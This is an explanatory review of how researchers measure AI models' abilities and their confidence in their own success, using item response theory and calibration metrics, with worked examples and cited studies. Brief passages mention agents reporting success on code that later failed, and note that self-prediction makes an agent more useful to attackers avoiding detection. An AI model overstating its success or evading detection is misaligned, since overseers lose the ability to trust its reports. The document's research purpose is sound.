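# Jointly modelling AI capability and AI predictions of its own capability

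## What are ability, difficulty and self-predicted ability?

Researchers test an AI model by giving it tasks and checking which ones it solves. They can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed at each task. Joint modelling uses both kinds of data together to estimate, on one common scale, what the model can do and what it predicts it can do. The tools come from psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, and mainly from item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a record of who answered which questions correctly. Psychologists have built full joint models of people's results and confidence, but work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, has so far used only parts of the method.

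### Two tables

The data come in two tables with the same rows and columns. In the invented example below, four AI models each attempt six items (individual tasks or questions in a test). A 1 marks a success and a 0 a failure.

| Results | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
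| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

The second table holds each model's stated confidence, the probability of success that it reports for itself on that item.

| Stated confidence | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| Model B | 97% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 86% |
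| Model C | 90% | 80% | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| Model D | 95% | 92% | 88% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 83% |

Model D solves half as many items as model B, yet its predictions are nearly as high. These predictions are in-advance confidences, which a model states before it attempts the item. A model states after-the-fact confidence once it has produced an answer.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected a real pair of tables in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*. They gave 100 medical questions to 20 language models, then showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Because 20 rows are few for this kind of statistics, they ran every model under five prompting strategies and treated each combination of model and strategy as a separate test-taker.

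The obvious summary of the first table is the share correct, and it has a flaw. On items 1 to 3 alone, models A and B tie at 100%. On items 4 to 6, A solves two and B solves one. The models are the same in both cases and only the choice of items differs. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score on a test of n items as

score = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

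where zᵢ is the difficulty of item i and s(z) is the model's expected success rate at difficulty z. The curve s belongs to the model. The list of difficulties belongs to whoever built the test, and the average blends the two. The effect is not small in practice: in 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks (standard test sets) that they examined, the items would have to shift by at least a tenth of the full difficulty range, on average, to be evenly spread. An even spread is only a neutral default, but two tests that depart from it in different directions can rank the same pair of models differently.

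### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, pulls the two ingredients apart. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b, and puts both on the same scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The same formula is simpler in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their natural logarithm, written logit P, is θ − b.

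A model with ability 1 has log-odds of 1 on an item of difficulty 0, so its chance of success is 73%. On an item of difficulty 1, its log-odds are 0 and its chance is 50%. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model succeeds on it half the time. On an item of difficulty 3, the same model's chance drops to 12%.

A weaker model with ability 0 succeeds 50% of the time at difficulty 0 and 5% at difficulty 3. The stronger model leads it by 23 percentage points on the first item and 7 on the second, so the gap in share correct depends on the items. The ratio of the two models' odds of success is e^(1 − 0), about 2.7, on every item, because the difficulty cancels. As Stanford University's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains, this cancellation permits comparisons between models that took different items, as long as the Rasch model fits the data. It may not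 fit if an AI model is strong in mathematics and weak in coding, because that model will beat a rival on some items and lose on others, and no single θ can describe it.

The two-parameter (2PL) model gives each item a second number, the item slope a, so that logit P = a(θ − b). The larger the slope, the more sharply the probability of success rises with ability. Textbooks often call the slope "discrimination", but in research on confidence that word means how well stated confidence separates the items a model solves from the items it fails.

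Sun and colleagues advise against measuring an item's difficulty by the share of models that fail it, because it matters how capable those models are. This objection is weaker than it seems when every model has attempted every item, because under the Rasch model the number of successes on an item then contains all the information the results provide about its difficulty. But when different models have attempted different items, an item that only weak models tried will look harder than it is.

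Ability and difficulty are latent quantities, which analysts infer from responses because they can't observe them directly. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) compares this to reading a thermometer. The height of the mercury is only a score, and people accept it as a temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. The share of correct answers is also only a score, and treating it as a measurement requires a justified theory of how ability produces answers. On the resulting scale, as with degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. Identification becomes a pressing question when no human has labelled the items' difficulty.

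A language model can attempt the same item many times from a fresh start, so a tester can directly estimate its probability of answering correctly and check whether the Rasch formula holds. People remember a question once they have answered it, so the tester sees only one answer from each person and has to infer the probability.

### Self-predicted ability and the ability gap

Once the items have difficulties, stated confidence can go on the same scale. The simplest way is to draw a straight line through a model's confidences, again in log-odds:

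logit c = α − κb

Here c is the model's stated confidence on an item of difficulty b. The confidence line has an intercept α, which sets the confidence at difficulty 0, and a slope κ, which is the rate at which confidence falls as items get harder. Self-predicted ability, θ*, is the difficulty at which this line crosses 50%, which is b = α/κ. Ability, θ, is the difficulty at which the model actually succeeds half the time, so the two are directly comparable. The difference θ* − θ is the ability gap, and a positive gap means that the model overestimates its ability.

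Suppose the model with ability 1 has a confidence line with α = 1.2 and κ = 0.6. Its self-predicted ability is 1.2/0.6 = 2, so its ability gap is 2 − 1 = +1.

| Item difficulty | Chance of success | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 92% |
| 0 | 73% | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 35% |

This model's stated confidence is slightly too low on the easiest item and far too high on the hardest. Its calibration gap (mean stated confidence minus the share of items solved) would therefore be negative on an easy test and positive on a hard one, while its ability gap would stay at +1.

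Under the Rasch model, every confidence is right only if κ = 1 and α = θ, so an ability gap of zero is not enough. A flatter line can cross 50% in the right place and still be too low on easy items and too high on hard ones, so the slope needs reporting along with the gap. In the invented data, models B and D also never state a confidence below 65%. Their lines cross 50% somewhere beyond the hardest item in the test, so any estimate of their self-predicted ability is an extrapolation.

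Scarce data cause a related problem when estimating ability. If a new model attempts five items and solves all five, the Rasch formula alone gives no finite estimate of its ability, since a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. The usual remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes the uncertainty about a parameter before observing the data. Bürkner (2019), in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, gives the example of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for the item parameters, which rules out absurd values and has little influence otherwise.

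A hierarchical model treats each AI model's parameters as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data too. Each estimate then moves partway towards the average, and moves furthest when the AI model has attempted few items. Bürkner notes that psychometricians nearly always model test-takers' abilities this way. The α and κ of each AI model's confidence line can also be drawn from a shared distribution. If that distribution includes θ as well, it can capture whether more able models tend to rate themselves higher.

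### What the two estimates are for

The most direct use of self-predicted ability is deciding which tasks an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) should attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine programming contracts in sequence. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would therefore earn nothing on average. All the models overestimated their chances of success. Their choices were roughly rational given these estimates, so overestimation explains their poor decisions.

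The latent scale can be used to find the tasks on which such an agent loses money. With equal stakes, the break-even chance of success is 50%. A risk-neutral agent accepts tasks up to difficulty θ* but ought to stop at θ, so it loses money on average on tasks in between. With other stakes, knowing these 50% points is not enough. If a failure costs nine times what a success earns, the break-even chance is 90%. The model in the example above has a 90% chance of success at a difficulty of about −1.2, but it states 90% confidence only at about −1.7. At these stakes, the agent would therefore turn down tasks between those two difficulties that would make money on average, even though it accepts too many tasks when the stakes are equal.

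An agent that can hand a task to a person has the same choice, with a third option. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent's stated confidence against the eventual outcomes of its tasks, until that confidence served as an early signal for triage. The agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would go wrong. Knowing that a task is likely to fail is often enough to decide whether to pass it to a human. The evidence comes mostly from small models in text-based environments.

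Better self-prediction also carries a risk. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more useful to an attacker. To gauge that risk, evaluators need to know both the agent's ability and its ability gap.

Developers send questions to whichever model reports the most confidence, or let a model abstain when its confidence is low. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, observe that these practices assume the confidence is informative about that particular model, when it might instead reflect which items are hard for language models in general. Similarly, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. Here, individual self-knowledge means whatever a model's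 confidence reveals about its own success beyond what is common to all models, and a small ability gap does not prove that a model has it.

### Who decides what is difficult

Everything above takes the difficulties as known, and there are two quite different ways to get them. One is to ask people. Test-builders use school grades, expert ratings or the number of reasoning steps in a solution. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method and fitted

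P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function from the Rasch formula, t is the human completion time and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The structure is familiar. Log t stands in for difficulty and log h for ability, although the slope β belongs to the agent and not to the item. The gain is a unit that anyone can understand.

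The other way is to infer difficulty from the models' own results, as the Rasch model does. The two methods can give very different estimates. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models and compared them with human measures of difficulty. Most rank correlations were weak (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with Rasch difficulty in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between inferred difficulty and human ratings.

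Human time tracks difficulty better on software tasks, though unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, inferred the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with human time. Difficulty generally rose with time, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks of equal length also vary greatly in difficulty for a given model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third.

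Inferred difficulty has its own drawbacks. It needs many solvers, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes, and they probably have to be varied. In *RIDE*, difficulties estimated from 11 models of a single family didn't match either the human ratings or the items' overall failure rates well. Sun and colleagues got stable estimates from 12 models chosen to range from weak to strong. Inferred difficulty also has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure that draws on item response theory, has no human anchor. It can therefore combine many benchmarks into one number, but Nguyen and Fithian consider that number harder to interpret than a length of time.

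## What do simple calibration metrics measure, and what do they mix together?

Most researchers who study how well language models predict their own success compare each stated confidence with the result on the same item and summarize the comparisons in one number, without inferring item difficulty. That number is usually the calibration gap, the expected calibration error, the Brier score or the area under the ROC curve. These metrics need only a stated confidence c and a result y for each item, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

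### Four metrics on ten items

Suppose a model attempts ten items, with these confidences and results.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The **calibration gap** is the mean stated confidence minus the share of items solved:

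gap = (1/n) × Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)

The model's average confidence is 67% and it solves 60% of the items, so its gap is +7 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The gap can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Here the confidence was too low on items 1 to 3, all of which the model solved, and too high on items 4 to 7, of which it solved half.

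**Expected calibration error** (ECE) prevents the cancelling. The analyst sorts the items into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and share solved in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of items:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean confidence in bin b − share solved in bin b|

With one bin for each confidence level, the example gives an ECE of 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.13. The result depends on the choice of bins, and merging the 70% and 90% bins lowers it to 0.07. ECE also tends to come out too high when there are few items. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that states 70% on four items can't solve exactly 70% of them, so that bin always adds some error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can also push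 its ECE towards zero by stating its overall success rate on every item.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The example scores 0.187. Perfect foresight would score 0, and a model that states 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of success on an item is p, the expected score on it is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c = p, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term measures how unpredictable the result is. No choice of confidence can reduce it, and it is largest on items where success and failure are equally likely.

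The **area under the ROC curve** (AUROC) measures discrimination. Draw one solved item and one failed item at random. AUROC is the probability that the solved item has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_solved > c_failed) + ½ × P(c_solved = c_failed)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as the share of bets you would win by backing the more confident of the two. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, of which 16 are in the right order and 6 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (16 + 3)/24, or 0.79.

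Changing one thing at a time shows what moves each metric.

| Data | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten items | +7 points | 0.13 | 0.187 | 0.79 |
| Every confidence 10 points higher | +17 points | 0.17 | 0.211 | 0.79 |
| 60% stated on every item | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Items 1 to 3 removed | +14 points | 0.14 | 0.263 | 0.58 |

Raising confidence by the same amount on every item worsens the gap, ECE and Brier score but not AUROC, because the order of the items stays the same. If accuracy is 60%, stating 60% on every item brings the gap and ECE to zero, but it worsens AUROC and the Brier score because the confidences no longer distinguish one item from another.

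The Brier score therefore combines calibration with discrimination. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, separate them with a standard decomposition:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + (share solved × share failed)

Calibration error here is the squared difference within each bin, and resolution is how widely the bins' success rates spread around the overall rate. For the original ten items, the sum is 0.020 − 0.073 + 0.240. The last term depends only on how many items the model solves, so an easier or harder test changes it directly.

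Removing the three easiest items changes all four metrics, although the model's confidences and results on the other seven are exactly as before.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports all these quantities for confidences stated in advance. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%), a gap of 51 points. ECE was 0.513, almost the same as the gap, because confidence was too high in every bin. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored.

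Yet the AUROC was 0.714. Four of the nine solved conjectures were among the 17 that the model rated at 75% or more, so a mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide what to try first. The entry rule probably inflated the gap, because a list of conjectures that a model rates above 50% will over-represent those it overrates.

### The same model on three tests

The effect of the item mix is easiest to see when a model's ability and confidence line are known exactly. For example, a model with ability 1 and the confidence line logit c = 1 − 0.5b has a self-predicted ability of 1/0.5 = 2, so its ability gap is +1. Three testers each give this model a long test in which all the items are equally difficult.

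| Item difficulty | Solved | Stated | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 82% | −6 points | 0.06 | 0.109 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12% | 38% | +26 points | 0.26 | 0.172 | 0.50 |

One tester will report that the model is underconfident, another that the same model is calibrated and a third that it is badly overconfident. Each is right about their own test. The Brier score is worst on the middle test, even though that is the only one where every confidence is correct, because a result with a 73% chance is harder to predict than one with an 88% or 12% chance.

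The gap changes sign where the model's log-odds of success equal its log-odds of stated confidence. Setting θ − b = α − κb gives

b = (θ − α) / (1 − κ)

which is 0 for this model. Whenever κ is below 1, the model is underconfident on items easier than this point and overconfident on harder ones. A test can also straddle the point and hide both errors. With four items of difficulty −1 for every item of difficulty 3, the calibration gap is almost exactly zero. ECE is 0.10, so it does reveal the problem, but another mixture would give another figure.

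AUROC is 0.50 in every row because the model states the same confidence throughout each test. The same model's AUROC is 0.62 on a test with equal numbers of items at difficulties 0 and 1, and 0.88 if the difficulties are −1 and 3. Its discrimination can therefore look useless or excellent depending on how widely the difficulties are spread. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any model with ability 1 whose confidence falls as difficulty rises would get these same values, whatever its α and κ. AUROC therefore contains no information about self-predicted ability here.

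Real data show the same dependence. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) divides the pairs behind AUROC into attempts at the same problem and attempts at different problems. If a model attempts each problem once, every pair compares different problems, and differences in difficulty alone could produce any AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) indicates the size of the effect, though it uses the probabilities that models assign to the words they write rather than the confidence they state. One such measure had an AUROC of 0.801 for pairs from different questions but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question. With all pairs pooled, the AUROC was 0.799, because 99% of them came from different questions.

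Pooling can also hide variation between subjects. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), one model's AUROC was 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports values of 0.77 to 0.89 on two question sets and 0.45 to 0.47 on a harder one, and attributes the drop to a limit of self-assessment. A narrower spread of difficulty in the harder set could also have contributed. Psychologists have a measure, meta-d′, intended to correct discrimination for task performance.

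Changing a test can shift a model's calibration score even when the model stays the same. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert questions, tried to exclude questions that existing models could answer, then found high calibration error in every model it tested. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in that benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the corrected items alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%.

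Calibration error doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model has no calibration error if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

### The hard-easy effect

The three-test example shows a pattern that psychologists have long called the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 11 language models, including five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their analyses beforehand. The six question sets covered general knowledge, science, reading, logic, detecting false answers and life expectancy. In most sets, the models gave their answer and their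 confidence in the same response.

On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That 9-point gap averages over large differences between tests. The table compares three of the models on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam.

| Model | SAT solved | SAT stated | SAT gap | LSAT solved | LSAT stated | LSAT gap |
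|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 83% | −16 | 45% | 71% | +26 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | −14 | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| GPT-o3 | 98% | 76% | −22 | 97% | 82% | −15 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o switch from underconfidence to overconfidence. GPT-o3 doesn't, but then the LSAT questions were easy for it.

Tests like these differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built *LifeEval*, which varies only difficulty. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probability for each guess. On average, the models stated a probability of 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%.

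The researchers also regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable chance of success. A coefficient near 1 means confidence hardly falls as the task gets harder. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others, and reached 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the effect persisted in the 4,188 responses that showed no sign of this.

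Newer models show the pattern too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the gap grew from +11 points on standard tasks to +37 on hard ones for GPT 5.2 mini, and from −2.5 to +20 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They derived confidence from ratings between 1 and 10, so the growth is better evidence than the absolute values of the gaps. In *Blind Spots* (2026), agents predicted their success at computer tasks before attempting them. Their predictions were lower on the harder of two benchmarks, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points.

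One exception comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which included questions that a model could not answer without access to a particular place or object, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models mostly stated 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and were right more often than that. Difficult questions may harm calibration less when a model recognises that they are difficult.

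### Is noise the explanation?

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. In their account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, had worked out the logic for people. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a rough impression s of their score, and also had an expectation m beforehand. Their best estimate lies in between:

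estimated score = w × m + (1 − w) × s

The weight w on the prior expectation is larger when the impression is noisier. Suppose m is 5 out of 10 and w is 0.4. People who got 9 right will estimate 7.4 on average, and people who got 2 right will estimate 3.2. They are all reasoning correctly from what they know, but they look biased because the researcher knows how hard the quiz was and they don't.

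For a language model, this kind of caution would produce a confidence line with a slope κ below 1. Something has to pull confidence towards a middle or habitual level, because random error in the stated numbers would not be enough on its own. When the researcher sets the difficulty, as in *LifeEval*, errors above and below mostly cancel in the average, except near 0% and 100%, where there is room to err in only one direction.

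That pull could come from discounting an unreliable impression, as Moore and Healy propose people do, or from a default confidence level that has little to do with the question. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, suspected a default in two of the three older models they tested, whose confidence changed little with their accuracy. They also found that all three were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Michael and colleagues did not measure noise separately, so we can't use their data to distinguish the two explanations, though Claude Haiku 3's nearly flat confidence fits a default better.

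Some of the hard-easy effect may also be a statistical artefact. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) noted that researchers often use the share of correct answers twice, once to judge how hard a test is and once to calculate overconfidence. An unlucky run of answers then makes both the test look harder and the test-taker look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of people answering two-choice general knowledge questions. After they corrected for this double use and for errors at the ends of the confidence scale, the effect almost disappeared.

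This criticism applies less to the language-model results. In *LifeEval*, both difficulty and the chance of success come from life tables, so luck doesn't affect either. The LSAT comparison used only 86 questions, but the resulting standard error of about 5 points on each model's accuracy is far too small to explain gaps of 26 and 50 points.

### Comparing models of different ability

The same problem arises when two models take the same test, because the test can be harder for one than for the other. If both state 90% confidence on every item, but one solves 80% and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30 despite their identical confidences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confounding by accuracy in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Across 40 comparisons of two models, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE, so the more accurate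 model tended to have the lower ECE.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how far to trust a stated confidence of 90% should prefer the stronger model, because its stated confidence is closer to how often it is right. But a researcher can't conclude that the stronger model is better at judging itself.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of accuracy. One of their methods gives the stronger model's failures more weight and its successes less, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's. With stated confidence, this reversed the ECE ranking in 53% of comparisons between large and small models. A serious drawback is that the reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that states 73% confidence on every item and solves 73% of them is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting it to 50% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.23.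 The reversals are good evidence that raw rankings depend on accuracy, but they don't establish that the adjusted rankings are correct.

### What the metrics do well

Simple metrics have advantages over a latent scale. They work with a single model, whereas inferring difficulty takes many models. They don't assume that one ability explains all the results or that confidence follows a straight line. Anyone with the confidences and results can recompute them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that most benchmarks already supply what is needed to compute them, but they found no calibration figures in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model releases.

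Simple calibration metrics depend on the mix of items tested, but this is harmless when the test resembles the work. Suppose a company tests an agent on a random sample of last month's customer requests. If next month's requests are similar, the calibration gap estimates how far the agent's predicted number of successes will exceed the real one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, on one set of research questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. A user with similar questions can act on those figures without knowing how hard each item is.

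## How are a model's predictions about itself collected, and does the method matter?

Researchers have different ways of asking a model to predict its own performance. They may ask before the model starts a task, partway through or after it finishes. They may ask for a percentage, a yes or no, or a forecast of the total score. They may ask in the conversation where the model does the task or in a new one. These choices affect both the answer the model gives and what that answer measures.

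### Before, during or after

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving an item. A perfect prediction made in advance would be 50%, while a perfect judgment of a finished answer would be 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Both kinds of estimate are calibrated over many attempts, but the first is about the model's chances on the item and the second is about one particular answer. An estimate made during the work is about an attempt that may already be going well or badly.

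Later estimates draw on more information, so they should be better, and on mathematics questions they are. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. In mathematics, the two closed models' AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and their calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Most other gains were small, and on logic questions the closed models' AUROC was higher before answering.

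Seeing the finished work seems to do little to improve coding agents' predictions of their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks that require substantial changes to existing software. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished code.

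| Model | Solved | Stated afterwards | AUROC in advance | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement seen in mathematics. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence. On one task, the copy that made its estimate in advance gave a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. The copy that saw the finished code gave 82%, but the code failed.

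Tests that an agent runs on its own code can be falsely reassuring too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of the failed submissions from ten models followed a clean run of the agent's own tests. In at least 43 of 300 failures, the agent had a clear warning, because a test that the submission later failed appeared in the agent's test output and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure.

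### Percentages, decisions and totals

Asking the model for a percentage confidence on every item gives the most information, because an analyst can plot confidence against difficulty and estimate both the intercept and the slope of the line. A yes-or-no decision shows only whether the model's confidence is above some threshold, which depends on the stakes and on the model's attitude to risk.

The model in the earlier example has ability 1 and self-predicted ability 2, with α = 1.2 and κ = 0.6. If it accepts only tasks on which it gives itself at least a 70% chance of success, it will accept tasks up to a difficulty of (1.2 − logit 0.7)/0.6, or about 0.6. An analyst who mistook this limit for self-predicted ability would calculate an ability gap of −0.4 instead of +1 and wrongly conclude that the model is underconfident.

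A predicted total score, such as the quiz-takers' estimates that Moore and Healy analysed, is equivalent to the sum of the test-taker's predicted chances of getting each item right. It is enough to calculate the calibration gap, but not the slope of the confidence line or how well confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers, because it doesn't show which items the test-taker expects to fail.

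### The same conversation or a fresh one

A model's prediction may change how it does the task if both happen in the same conversation. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) worried about this in *AgentTime*, where they asked coding agents how long a task would take. They later moved the forecast and the work into separate sessions.

Asking afterwards in the same conversation can also raise a model's stated confidence, because the answer appears as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When asked for a percentage, the models stated on average 18 points more confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama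 3.1 (July 2024) to 35 for the larger Qwen3 (April 2025).

A fresh conversation may not remove this bias. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated finished code in a new session and still scored its own code 23 points higher than code from other developers' models. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored GPT's code higher than its own.

The wording also matters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes how rewording the confidence question, without changing its meaning or the answer being judged, moved confidence enough to change decisions that depend on a cut-off. Kaddour and colleagues deliberately changed the meaning by telling the judging copy to look for bugs before it gave an estimate. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence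 almost equally on working code (11 points) and broken code (12 points), so it was no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence more on broken code, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Solving the task before predicting it

Reasoning models often do their thinking where the user can't see it. If a researcher asks such a model how likely it is to solve a short programming task, it can write the program in its hidden reasoning, check it and report its confidence in the result. The researcher then records that confidence as a prediction, although the model gave it after attempting the task. The forecast also loses much of its practical value, because it no longer saves the time and compute of an attempt.

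Barkan and colleagues told models not to solve the problem, but nobody can verify that a model obeyed if its reasoning is hidden. They therefore also set the reasoning budget to zero in their experiments on short tasks, so the results describe reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, which is not how people use them for hard problems.

Longer tasks avoid the problem without this restriction. An agent can't repair a large software project just by thinking, because it has to read files and run code. Kaddour and colleagues let the copy that made the prediction read the project's files but not change them or run anything. In *Blind Spots*, three models from 2026 saw only the description of a task that would take many commands to complete. All three were overconfident on the easier of the two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 by 13 points and the much smaller Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

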